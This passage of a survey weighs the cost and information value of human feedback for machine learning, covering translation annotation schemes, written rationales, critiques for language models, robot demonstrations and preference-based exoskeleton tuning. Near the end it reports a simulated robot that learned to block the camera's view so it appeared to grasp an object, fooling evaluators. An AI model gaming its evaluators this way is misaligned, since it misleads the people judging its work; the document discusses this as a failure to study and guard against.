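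The comparison of agreement is somewhat biased towards ESA, because the two MQM groups used different software and saw the translations in a different order. The researchers also asked annotators to judge the same passages again two months later. They conclude that people using ESA were more consistent. The Pearson correlation between a person's first and second scores was higher for ESA (0.40 against 0.19 for MQM), but Kendall's tau was lower (0.15 against 0.21).

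The researchers also replaced part of some translations with random words. ESA annotators gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time but marked the damaged words only 56% of the time. With MQM, the figures were 78% and 76%. ESA annotators evidently took some errors into account without marking them, so their scores contain information that the marks lack. When the researchers calculated ESA scores from the marks alone, the scores ranked systems less accurately. A program trained on ESA marks to locate errors would therefore learn from data in which many errors are unmarked.

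WMT adopted ESA the same year, as Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) report in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. The 2024 data contain nearly 50,000 translated passages, according to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025). At the speeds in the table, averaged over annotators, marking 50,000 passages would take about 470 hours with ESA and about 680 hours with MQM, which costs twice as much per hour.

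### Marking errors side by side

An annotator who sees translations one at a time may notice an error in one and overlook the same error in another. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether showing two translations together would help. Professional translators judged news translations in three ways: MQM on one translation, MQM on two side by side, and a plain comparison with the options "much better", "better" and "about the same". The same three people judged each passage in all three ways. The researchers paired systems of similar quality, which made the choices hard.

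| Measure | MQM, one at a time | MQM, side by side | Plain comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the better translation, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement on the better translation, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Shared errors marked in both translations, Chinese to English | 26.8% | 67.5% | |
| Shared errors marked in both translations, English to German | 45.1% | 78.7% | |

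The agreement figure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Side-by-side marking did best in both language pairs, but even 0.36 is low. The improvement in marking was much larger. It partly carried over to translations that the annotators hadn't seen together, perhaps because they had learned what to look for.

Song and colleagues estimate that plain comparisons cost about a third less than MQM. The saving is probably no larger because people have to read the original and the translations with either method. Song and colleagues also suggest that plain comparisons had lower agreement than side-by-side marking because annotators who don't mark errors have to weigh accuracy, style and everything else in their heads. In both side-by-side methods, people agreed most on the shortest passages, so agreement may also be lower when people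 compare long replies.

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to ESA and measured how long it took. Professional translators judged how nine systems and a human translator had translated 97 English passages into Japanese, with one to four translations on screen at a time.

| Translations on screen | Seconds per translation | Errors marked per translation | Seconds per error | Average gap between two annotators' scores |
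|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 1.9 | 40.5 | 20.0 points |
| 2 | 55.4 | 1.3 | 42.2 | 19.0 points |
| 3 | 53.7 | 1.5 | 35.3 | 17.0 points |
| 4 | 59.3 | 1.6 | 38.2 | 19.0 points |

Showing annotators three translations at once instead of one cut the time per translation by 31% and brought different annotators' scores closer together. But they also marked about a fifth fewer errors, and the time per error fell by only 13%, so part of the time saved may come from less thorough marking. Individual annotators didn't become more consistent. When they scored the same translation twice, their two scores differed by an average of 9.7 points with one translation on screen and 10.5 with three.

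In *Contrastive ESA*, annotators took about four minutes in total to assess four translations of one passage, including the marking. Only one of the six annotators asked said they could handle four translations at once, and the researchers recommend three. *Contrastive ESA* found that showing a strong translation on the same screen lowers another translation's score by about half a point, which is small compared with the gaps between most systems.

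Annotators save some of this time by reading the original only once. Chatbot replies to the same question may have little in common beyond the prompt, which is often short, so showing several together would probably save less time than it does with translations.

### The 2026 campaign

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that people judged translations for half of the 30 language pairs in the 2025 campaign. For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to show annotators several translations at once. It also planned for people to judge nearly every system, instead of using automatic scores to drop the weak ones first. To keep this affordable, annotators would see fewer translations from the weaker systems as the campaign went on.

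The sampling favors the top systems because most people want to know which systems are best, not whether the ninth beats the tenth. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* that, under certain assumptions, one good rule is to sample each system in proportion to one divided by its current rank. With ten systems, the leader would get 34% of the annotators' effort and the last system 3.4%.

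Researchers are also still changing the questions they ask annotators. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) had annotators judge eight translations at once and give separate scores for accuracy and fluency, much as WMT did in 2006.

Programs can now do part of this work. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes an evaluator built on language models that finds errors about as well as experts do, for roughly a twentieth of the cost. But automatic scores can fail in ways that a human reader wouldn't. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, used automatic scores to pick the best of up to 26 translations for each of 3,277 documents in the 2026 campaign. About 145 of the chosen translations were in the wrong language, mostly fluent Russian or Ukrainian where the task called for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. Adding a penalty for the wrong language fixed this. But where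 the program hadn't selected available translations from the leading language models, the campaign's annotators still scored its picks up to 17 points below the strongest systems.

### Reliable rankings from noisy labels

Labels that are good enough to rank systems can still be a poor guide to the quality of a single text. Two groups that used MQM on the same German translations put 74 of 78 pairs of systems in the same order. On single passages, their scores had a Kendall's tau of only 0.19 (or 0.12 in the researchers' separate calculation of agreement). One group marked an average of 0.53 errors per passage and the other 3.37. Two months later, even the same annotator marked an overlapping error only 29% of the time.

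Averaging scores over many passages can identify the better system even when individual scores are unreliable. In the Japanese experiment with one translation on screen, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.3 points higher than Claude 4. But two annotators who scored the same translation differed by an average of 20 points, so their differences have a standard deviation of about 25 if the errors are normally distributed. Suppose Gemini's translation really is 4.3 points better on every passage and the errors are independent. Comparing one score for each translation would then identify the better one only 57% of the time. Comparing averages over all 97 passages would identify the better system about 95% of the time.

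A learner that infers a reward function needs to tell good texts from bad ones rather than rank systems. Knowing which model is better on average doesn't help when both replies in a comparison come from the same model, as they often do in chatbot training. A perfect ranking of ten systems contains at most 21.8 bits, however many thousand labels go into it, so a reward learner has to get its information from the individual labels.

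Noisy labels can still be useful for training a model, because it fits one rule to all of them and random errors partly cancel out, much as they do in a system's average score. This works best for qualities that appear in many texts, such as politeness or length. If a mistranslated dosage occurs in only three passages, there are few labels to average, so an annotator who misses it does more harm.

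Some errors that barely affect a ranking of systems can distort what a reward learner learns. If each annotator scores every system's version of a document, a strict annotator lowers all the scores about equally, so the ranking stays the same. But when the scores are used as training labels, the texts she scored will look worse than equally good texts scored by a lenient colleague. Asking annotators to compare texts avoids this problem, as does training the learner only on differences between scores given on the same screen. Neither method removes a bias that most annotators share, such as the tendency to reward fluency more than accuracy in direct assessment.

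Organisers can also pay several people to label each text. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2026) found that averaging annotations raised agreement by up to 0.11. Averaging four independent labels halves the random error in a text's score but costs four times as much as using one. For a learner that fits one rule to all texts, it may be better to spend the extra money on labelling new texts. Repeated labels are more valuable for a test set, where each label has to be right.

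The 2026 sampling plan makes the difference in purpose more important. Concentrating on the leading systems improves the top of the ranking but leaves fewer labels on bad translations, and a reward learner needs some of those to recognise what to avoid. Anyone who collects labels for training should therefore check how well a method works on single texts before relying on its record at ranking systems. Damaging some of the texts on purpose, as Kocmi and colleagues did, is a way to check this that takes little extra work.

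## Experiments that add written explanations to labels

An annotator has to read a film review and notice what the reviewer praised or complained about before she can say whether it recommends the film. She already has a reason when she answers, but an ordinary label records only the answer. Writing the reason down might therefore add a lot of information for a few seconds' work. Annotators who mark errors in a translation before scoring it do something similar.

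The case against explanations is that they are slow to write, while a label takes one click, and that the learner may be unable to use them. A program that infers a reward function, for example, has to turn "it felt careless" into numbers.

### How much an explanation has to add

Suppose a label takes t seconds and teaches the learner an amount g, while an explanation takes another e seconds and teaches it h more. Explaining is the better use of the annotator's time if

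(g + h) / (t + e) > g / t, or equivalently h / g > e / t

An explanation that doubles the time per item is worthwhile only if it more than doubles what the learner gains from the item, because the annotator could have labelled a second item in the same time. If the explanation adds only 10% to the time, it needs to increase that gain by just over 10%.

In the mug task with 242 possible preferences, an ideal comparison provides one bit. If the owner adds that she chose the route because it kept the mug further from her laptop, only the 81 preferences that include this wish remain. The learner has gained about 1.6 bits in total, so the explanation is worthwhile if it adds less than about 60% to her time. Most comparisons provide less than one bit, so explanations can add more to them.

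### Marked passages in film reviews

In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had people highlight the phrases in film reviews that would persuade someone to see a film or avoid it. Their program then deleted a highlighted phrase from the review and learned to be less confident about the shortened version. It could therefore learn which words mattered without having to understand why.

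Two paid students and two of the researchers labelled reviews, marking passages in some but not others. The table shows how long a review of typical length would take at their average speeds.

| Annotator | Label only | Label and passages | Ratio | Passages per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 62 seconds | 98 seconds | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Student 2 | 28 seconds | 124 seconds | 4.5 | 10.1 |
| Researcher 1 | 37 seconds | 71 seconds | 1.9 | 6.5 |
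| Researcher 2 | 104 seconds | 248 seconds | 2.4 | 11.4 |

Three of the four took roughly twice as long. The second student had the highest ratio, partly because they were the fastest at plain labels and marked twice as many passages as the first student.

The researchers then trained the program with passages marked in none, half or all of the reviews:

| Reviews labelled | Accuracy, none marked | Accuracy, half marked | Accuracy, all marked |
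|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 86.9% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 88.5% | 91.7% | 92.2% |

The program learned slightly more from 800 reviews with marked passages than from 1,600 with labels alone. It did almost as well when only 400 of the 800 had marked passages, which suggests that each marked review was as useful as about three plain ones. On these figures, everyone but the second student would have used their time better by marking passages in half the reviews than by labelling more reviews. The experiment can't settle this for the second student, who could have given about 2,200 plain labels in the same time, because the program had at most 1,600 to learn from.

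The advantage of 800 marked reviews over 1,600 plain ones is small, though. The test set had 200 reviews, so a difference of 0.8 percentage points is fewer than two reviews. The gain from marking all 1,600 is much clearer, since it removed about a third of the program's errors. One researcher, who already knew the correct labels, marked all the passages used for training, and the times above don't include that researcher's.

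Annotators could probably save time by marking less. In experiments by Zaidan and colleagues, the program learned about as well from a random fraction of the marked passages in every review as from all the marked passages in the same fraction of reviews. They suspect that a "lazy" annotator who marks only the most noticeable phrases would help the program even more for the time spent, because those phrases are quick to find and may also be the most useful.

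### Excerpts that improve the label

An explanation can help even if the learner never uses it. *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) asked workers on Mechanical Turk whether web pages were relevant to a search. In one version of the task, workers also had to paste two or three sentences from the page to support their judgement. For each version, the researchers collected five judgements per page on 700 pages and checked them against existing expert labels.

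| Measure | Label only | Label and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |
| Accuracy of one worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined | 86% | 92% |

The researchers ignored the excerpts when they calculated these accuracies, so the whole improvement came from better labels. Someone who has to find a supporting passage can't just click and move on. In terms of the noisy-rationality model, the request seems to have raised β. (It may also have driven away careless workers, since people on Mechanical Turk choose which tasks to do.)

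Adding explanations worked better here than collecting more labels. Three judgements with excerpts were more accurate than five without (nearly 90% versus 86%) and took less time (about 87 seconds of work versus 135).

The gain for a single worker is probably smaller than the table suggests. If five workers are each right 65% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority should be right about 76% of the time, not 86%. An individual accuracy of about 72% would fit better. Even so, a yes/no answer carries 0.28 bits when it is right 80% of the time and 0.14 bits when it is right 72% of the time, so the excerpts would nearly double the information for 7% more time.

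That 7% applies only to workers who completed at least 20 tasks, who made up 8% of the workers and gave about half the judgements. Even these workers took longer on their early answers, and they sped up more slowly when they had to supply excerpts, so each explanation would take longer in a short campaign. Careful annotators also have less room to improve. Those in the film study already chose the right label at least 92% of the time.

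The excerpts also made checking easier. When McDonnell and colleagues showed a second worker the first worker's judgement and excerpt, the second worker corrected 82% of the mistakes and introduced no new ones. Together, the two workers took about 55 seconds and reached 85% accuracy, which is similar to the accuracy of five judgements without excerpts, which took more than twice as long.

Open-ended arguments are a more expensive way to catch mistakes. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues studied questions so difficult that most workers get them wrong, so collecting more votes doesn't help. Some workers justified their answers, and others reconsidered theirs after reading the opposing argument. This can correct an error that most workers share, but paying people to write and read arguments leaves less money for labels, and it isn't clear that arguments are the better use of that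 money on easier questions.

### From a reason to a claim about features

To use the content of an explanation, the learner needs a model of why the person gave it. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, imagine an annotator who knows the true weight of each feature and picks passages with some randomness. The program infers the weights from the passages, much as the noisy-rationality model infers a reward function from a choice. If the mug's owner says "it went over my laptop", a large weight on distance from the laptop becomes more likely.

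*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds reasons to comparisons of robot motion. The learner receives two stretches of behaviour, along with the person's choice between them and the reason for it. From the choice alone, the learner could attribute the preference to any feature that happens to differ between the two, such as the curve of the path.

A reason can also become a rule for labelling examples that nobody has read. Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018), in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, used this method to find relationships in text. An annotator might label two people as married and explain that the words "his wife" appear between their names. A program turns that explanation into a rule and uses it to label more text. A classifier is then trained on these labels, though many of them are wrong. In three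 tasks, people produced classifiers of about the same quality 5 to 100 times faster than with labels alone.

That is by far the largest saving in any of these studies, but it depends on plenty of unlabelled text and on reasons that a simple rule can express. "This reply is condescending" may be a good reason to reject a chatbot's answer, but no list of words would reliably identify condescension.

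### Critiques that guide a revision

When the learner is a language model, researchers don't have to turn written explanations into rules or weights. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues asked annotators to describe the most important shortcoming of a machine-written summary. A language model used the critique to write five revisions, and a model picked the one that seemed to follow the critique best. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on the chosen revisions, without inferring a reward function from the critiques.

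The annotators also wrote an ideal summary of each post and compared two other machine summaries, so the researchers could test several kinds of feedback on the same 5,000 posts. Human judges then compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

| Source of the summaries | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| Existing model, without further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained on that model's summaries | 27.3% |
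| GPT-3 trained on human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on revisions from critiques | 31.3% |
| The critique-trained model, with comparisons used to pick the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

Critiques did slightly better than demonstrations, but each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Comparisons did better than either when the researchers used them to pick the best of 64 summaries from the existing model. Combining critiques and comparisons worked best, though annotators had to do both kinds of work.

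A critique of one fault is probably quicker to write than a whole summary. If so, critiques would teach the model more per minute of writing than demonstrations, even if one critique taught it only as much as one demonstration. But Scheurer and colleagues report only a total cost of $40,000 for the data and the human evaluations, so we can't tell from their study how much each kind of feedback achieved per minute.

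Part of the improvement also needed no critique. Judges preferred the model's revised summary to the original 59.4% of the time when the model revised without a critique and 63.9% of the time when it had one. The annotator's time therefore has to be justified by the extra 4.5 percentage points, or by the more specific result that the model fixed the annotator's main complaint 50% of the time with the critique and 31% without it.

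In 2023, models had a seriously limited ability to use written feedback. In a separate test, the researchers told models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence. The largest version of GPT-3 produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and the next largest did so 8.2% of the time. Language models now follow such instructions much better, so these results probably understate how much a critique helps a current model.

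### Marking spans in long replies

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports more recent times for feedback on language models. Annotators spent 419 seconds per pair comparing two long replies to a difficult question, and 455 seconds when they also highlighted what they liked and disliked and gave some description of each highlight.

The extra 36 seconds is almost exactly the time that passages added for the first student and the first researcher in the film study. It increased the student's time by 60% and the researcher's by 90%, but the increase here was only 9%, because reading two long replies already took most of the time. Explanations therefore add relatively little to the total time when the material is long and hard to judge.

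A language model then rewrote each disliked passage, and the learner treated the original and the rewrite as another comparison. Each pair of replies produced 10.4 comparisons on average, so the study describes collecting each comparison as more than nine times faster. That overstates the gain if the new comparisons overlap or the rewrites aren't better. But the extra 36 seconds are worthwhile even if each of the 9.4 additional comparisons is worth only about 1% as much as an ordinary one.

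### Comparative language about a robot's motion

A person who tells a robot to "move further from the stove" is comparing the motion she saw with one she hasn't seen. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) use such sentences to learn a reward function. They first train a program to represent motions as points and sentences as directions between them. Moving from the point for the motion she saw in the direction of her sentence gives the point for an imagined motion that stays further from the stove. They then treat her comment as an ordinary comparison in which she chose the imagined motion over the real one.

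The learner also uses the fact that she could have said something else. If she mentions the stove instead of the speed, keeping away from the stove probably matters more to her, so the learner ranks the motion imagined from her comment above those that other comments would have produced. This again treats her feedback as a choice from a set of options. The kitchen task had three features (speed, distance from a pan and success at picking up a spoon), and asking for more or less of one of them gives six possible comments. A comment could therefore carry up to 2.6 bits, against one bit for a comparison.

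Ten people taught the robot with both comments and comparisons, with 20 answers each. Comments took 11.3% less time per answer, even with typing, because people watched one motion instead of two. People also rated the motions learned from comments more highly over the whole session. Nine of the ten found comments time-efficient, while one found comparisons time-efficient. But more people found comparisons convenient (eight) than comments (six).

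In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık, one of the researchers, later describes the method as almost twice as fast as comparisons. That figure may also reflect the smaller number of answers the method needs, since the measured time saved per answer was much smaller. The experiment also chose the motions at random, which wastes many comparisons, so it doesn't show whether comments would beat comparisons the learner had chosen to be informative.

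The method also needs data before anyone can comment. For the kitchen task, Yang and colleagues collected 321 motions and matched them with 496 sentences, and the robot can use only comments about objects in that data. If a comparison takes 20 seconds, a comment saves about 2.3 seconds, so recovering an hour of set-up through speed alone would take almost 1,600 answers. Comments have to make up most of that time by teaching the robot more.

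Explanations teach less when the learner misunderstands them. The program matched a sentence to the right direction of change about 83% of the time in one simulated task and 85% in another. If the learner in the mug task always recognises the right feature but reverses the direction 15% of the time, the owner's remark about the laptop yields about one bit instead of 1.6, which is no more than an ideal comparison yields.

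### Explanations that models write

Programs can also produce the reasons. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) found that passages marked by a program improved text classification as much as passages marked by people. The program's passages took no annotator time, so the result doesn't measure how much effort explaining takes a person. But if a program can mark the same passages for free, it is hard to justify paying someone to mark them, even if it takes little time.

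*From Weights to Words* (2026) uses language models to describe the dimensions on which preferences depend, and suggests using those dimensions to get more informative annotations from people. Robots that name the feature they are unsure about already do this in a simple way. In the study by Merker and colleagues, these hints helped people focus but could conflict with their wish to balance several aims.

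A model could also draft a reason for the annotator to accept or reject, which should be quicker than writing one. But she might accept a plausible reason that isn't her own. Baldridge and Palmer suspected a similar problem when their less experienced linguist worked from suggested labels. A fair test would therefore have to measure how much time the draft saves and check whether people give the same reasons when they haven't seen a draft.

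## Tasks that people cannot easily demonstrate

Most of the tasks described so far are ones that people could do themselves. The mug's owner can carry coffee around a laptop, and an annotator who criticises a summary could usually write a better one. When someone can't demonstrate a task, or can do so only slowly and badly, the other kinds of feedback matter more. She may be unable to demonstrate it for several reasons, and they call for different remedies:

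| Obstacle | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| She can't control the machine | Steering a robot arm with a joystick | A better interface |
| Her body doesn't match the robot's | Moving faster than the robot can follow | Telling her what the robot can do |
| She lacks the skill | Writing a good summary of a legal ruling | Hiring an expert, or asking her to compare or correct |
| Nobody has the skill | Proving an unsolved theorem | Comparing attempts, if people can recognise a good one |

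When controls or bodies make a task hard to demonstrate, the difficulty depends on the equipment, so engineers can reduce it. Demonstrations that seem hard to give today may therefore become easy, even if the task and the person stay the same.

### Better controls make demonstrations cheaper

In *DexDirect*, ten people controlled the same robot arm in three ways. They dragged it by a handle, moved a smartphone that it followed, or moved their own arm in front of a camera. Each time, the same software copied their finger movements to the robot's hand. None of them had used the methods before. After a minute of practice, they repeated each task as many times as they could in two minutes, or three minutes for removing a block from a Jenga tower. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the average time a successful attempt took.

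| Task | Dragging the arm | Smartphone | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a Jenga block | 94%, 10.5 s | 69%, 49.8 s | 44%, 35.5 s |
| Unplugging a USB connector | 95%, 5.9 s | 81%, 10.4 s | 39%, 17.8 s |
| Turning a platform and moving a cube | 96%, 8.4 s | 85%, 22.0 s | 50%, 47.1 s |
| Erasing a whiteboard | 91%, 13.9 s | 56%, 39.1 s | 0% |
| Typing three letters | 71%, 6.6 s | 32%, 17.5 s | 0% |

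The ten participants spent a total of 110 minutes on each method, producing 481 successful demonstrations by dragging the arm, 151 with the smartphone and 28 with the camera. Including time spent on failed attempts, each successful demonstration took about 14 seconds by dragging, 44 seconds with the smartphone and four minutes with the camera. The researchers later used 200 demonstrations to train a robot to move a cube, and it succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts. At the rates in the user study, collecting that many would take 46 minutes by dragging, 2.4 hours with the smartphone and 13 hours with the camera.

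Differences this large can change which kind of feedback is best. In the example with four routes past the laptop, a demonstration at β = 2 gave more information per minute than ten-second comparisons only if it took less than about 29 seconds. Dragging the arm would take less time than that and using the smartphone would take more, although the person wants the same thing in both cases.

Dragging also had the lowest workload, at 2.01 on an adapted version of NASA-TLX, against 3.08 for the smartphone and 3.81 for the camera. It scored worse only on physical demand (3.23 against 2.72 and 2.62). Each person did only 11 minutes of timed work with each method, so the study can't show how tiring it is to drag an arm all afternoon. The researchers developed the dragging method but rebuilt the camera system from its published description, so a better-tuned camera system might perform better.

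*How Should We Teach Robots?*, by a separate group, reports a similar pattern with simpler equipment. Eight people taught a robot arm three tasks by guiding it with their hands, using a joystick, or making gestures that a sensor tracked. The robot then replayed each recorded motion at least three times.

| Method | Picking up a peg | Touching a point with a probe | Wrapping a cable |
|---|---|---|---|
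| Guiding by hand | 88%, 17 s | 83%, 20 s | 58%, 24 s |
| Joystick | 99%, 26 s | 80%, 39 s | 53%, 65 s |
| Gestures | 93%, 38 s | 72%, 42 s | 49%, 75 s |

The joystick was the most reliable method for picking up the peg, which needs little more than a straight downward reach. Dividing the time by the success rate shows roughly how long each method took per successful replay. Guiding took the least time in all three tasks, with 20 seconds against 26 for the joystick on the peg task, and 41 against 123 on the cable task. But the joystick was the least physically demanding method, and someone who can't lift an arm or stand beside the robot may be unable to use the fastest method.

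### Motions that the robot cannot copy

People can avoid controlling the robot by performing the task with their own hands while holding a copy of its gripper. This feels natural, but the robot may not be able to make the same motion. Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, built a system that predicts how closely the robot could follow each motion. It signals this prediction either by colouring the path on a screen afterwards or by making the handle vibrate during the motion.

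Fifteen people moved a peg from one vial to another around an obstacle, 30 times without guidance and 30 times with it. Robots that learned from the unguided demonstrations failed in all 150 attempts, even though the demonstrations were easy to give and people had done the task correctly. With guidance, the robots' success rate was 66% for vibration alone, 78% for a screen alone and 90% for both.

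Guidance probably explains only part of the improvement. Everyone gave the unguided demonstrations first, so they had more practice by the time they received guidance. The learning program also ignored motions that the robot couldn't follow, but only in the guided versions. Guidance can also add work. In a second task, tracing circles without exceeding the robot's top speed, people who had only the vibrating handle reported more effort and frustration.

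### A backflip learned from comparisons

Even with better controls, a person couldn't steer a one-legged robot through a backflip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes how a simulated robot learned to do one without any demonstration. The robot began by moving at random. A person watched pairs of one- or two-second clips and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. The program fitted a reward function to these choices, trained the robot to increase that reward, and selected new pairs for the person to compare where several estimates of the reward disagreed.

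OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. That time is plausible, because contractors on the other tasks took three to five seconds per comparison, and at that pace 900 comparisons would take 45 to 75 minutes. OpenAI calls the answers 900 bits of feedback, but they could have contained at most that much information. The researchers made the backflip comparisons themselves, so the result doesn't show how long someone unfamiliar with the method would need.

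The short clips kept people's effort low. Christiano and colleagues say they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work in which people judged whole runs, but needed less than ten times as much human time. The robot needed about 70 hours of practice in simulation, which runs much faster than real time. A real robot would have had to practice for the full 70 hours.

The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, and it produced a backflip that they found much less elegant. Comparisons took less than half as long and gave a better result, though the people judging the result were the same people who had chosen what to reward.

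Some people can do backflips, so the backflip is a less clear case of missing skill than it seems. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) used a YouTube video of a person doing one to teach the same kind of robot, with human feedback to help account for the differences between the two bodies. Part of the obstacle in 2017 was the lack of a way to translate a person's movements into those of a one-legged robot.

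Later work reduced the number of answers or the time each one took. With *Preference Transformer* (2023), a robot learned repeated double backflips from 300 human answers. Its reward function took earlier moments into account, so it could count rotations. A version that scored each moment separately failed. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) grouped similar attempts on screen so that people could compare whole groups at once. Teaching a double backflip this way took 1,032 preferences and 34 minutes, or about two seconds per preference. In a test with experts, the interface produced 86.7% more preferences than ordinary pairs. However, several preferences can come from a single judgement, so each one probably carries less information.

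### Walking in an exoskeleton

An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that moves or supports the wearer's limbs. Someone who can't walk without one can't show it how she would like to walk. Even an able-bodied person would struggle, because the Atalante exoskeleton has 12 motorised joints and comfort depends on how they move together. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, argue that wearers also find it hard to give reliable scores, so the researchers ask them which of two walks felt better.

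A person wearing an exoskeleton can tell the program that adjusts its gait whether the latest walk was better or worse than the one before. Each new comparison then takes one walk instead of two, provided the wearer remembers the previous one. In tests on three able-bodied people, with 20 walks each, the program found a different preferred step length for each person. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020) extended the approach to six settings and six able-bodied people.

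In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned six settings of a hip exoskeleton with 20 comparisons, in trials with five people. The resulting model predicted wearers' preferences with 90.7% accuracy. An earlier method they cite needed 50 rounds for four settings. Twenty comparisons carry at most 20 bits, just enough to pick one of ten levels for each of six settings, so the program must rely heavily on the assumption that similar settings feel similar.

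Comparisons usually take little physical effort, but an exoskeleton wearer has to walk for every answer. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) reports a thorough survey of preferences in which healthy adults judged 101 patterns of ankle assistance at each of three speeds, or 303 in total, and could rest longer when they needed to. A patient with weak legs might manage only a small fraction of that.

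It is also unclear how much the tuning helps. Liu and colleagues found that people used 14.5% to 15.4% less energy with the tuned exoskeleton than when walking without assistance. That saving includes any benefit of having an exoskeleton at all, so it doesn't show how much the comparisons added. In *The Impact of Gait Pattern Personalization* (2025), ten people tried a standard gait, a randomly chosen one, and one predicted from their body measurements and walking speed. Personalisation made little difference to their comfort or enjoyment in the short term, and getting used to the machine mattered much more. Gaits chosen by comparison might do better than predicted ones, but a fair test would have to include a good standard setting.

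### From writing answers to comparing them

Almost anyone who can read can write a summary or an answer, but often not a very good one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) describe imitating human-written summaries as only a rough proxy for writing good ones. They had people choose the better of two summaries, then trained a model to produce the kind people chose.

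Meta's report on its Llama 2 models (Touvron and colleagues, 2023) describes the same change in chatbot training. Many of the researchers at first favoured written answers, because each one contains more information than a choice between answers. But the quality of the writing varied widely between annotators, and the model learned from the poor answers as well as the good ones. The ability of the best writers also limited the model's performance. Annotators were more consistent when they compared answers, and they could recognise answers that were better than any they could write.

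The Llama 2 team stopped collecting written examples after 27,540. When they checked 180 of them, the model's own answers were often as good as the human ones, so they put more effort into comparisons. This is one company's account of its experience, not a timed experiment. The comparisons also came after training on thousands of written answers had made the model good enough to produce answers worth comparing.

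In 2025, DeepSeek reported going further with problems whose answers a program can check. One of its R1 models, R1-Zero, learned to reason about maths and code without first imitating worked solutions. Its reasoning was hard to read, so the developers started the main R1 model on thousands of examples. Some of these were R1-Zero outputs that people had tidied up, which is closer to correcting than to demonstrating.

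### Recognising a good result

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks in which people can recognise the right behaviour but can't necessarily demonstrate it. Robotics has many such tasks. According to *POLAR* (2022), tuning a walking robot by hand is laborious, but people can easily see which of two walks is better. OpenAI reports that programs trained on comparisons sometimes played Atari games better than humans, which is hard to achieve by copying human play.

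Mathematics has a more exact version of the idea. For many problems, such as a large sudoku, checking a solution is quick, but every known method of finding one can be very slow. No one knows whether all such problems can be solved quickly, which is the question of whether P equals NP. *GPT 2 preference learning* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that if P equals NP, creating great art would reduce to the "seemingly easier" task of writing a program that recognises it.

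His caution is justified, because the advantage of recognising over doing can disappear in at least three ways.

Comparing videos of a task takes longer when the task is longer. A backflip fits into a two-second clip, but a robot that restocks a supermarket shelf takes about 46 seconds per run. Watching two complete runs takes about a minute and a half, so 900 comparisons would take about 23 hours. Shorter clips would help only if the person could tell from a fragment how the whole run would turn out. In the lunar lander study, comparing two videos took longer than flying the spacecraft once.

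Technical results can also be hard to judge, because checking them can take nearly as much skill as producing them. A non-programmer can see that a program runs, but not that it will fail on an unusual input. Under the noisy-rationality model, a judge who misses such failures has a lower β. If each of two answers is equally likely beforehand to be the better one, a choice that is right 90% of the time provides about 0.53 bits, and one that is right 60% of the time provides about 0.03. The less reliable judge would have to answer about 18 times as many questions to provide the same information. Even experts can struggle to tell apart two strong answers to a hard question.

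Deceptive results are worse, because more answers don't help. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to place its hand between the camera and the object, and the evaluators rewarded it because it appeared to be holding the object. When an illusion fools a judge more than half the time, extra comparisons make the learner more confident in the wrong reward.

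The developers solved this case by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth. This took much less skill than controlling the robot, but somebody first had to notice the illusion. Training on demonstrations of a real grasp wouldn't have rewarded it. Even a few rough demonstrations, if people can give them, may therefore be worth collecting to check what the robot learns from comparisons.

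### Corrections and the first attempt

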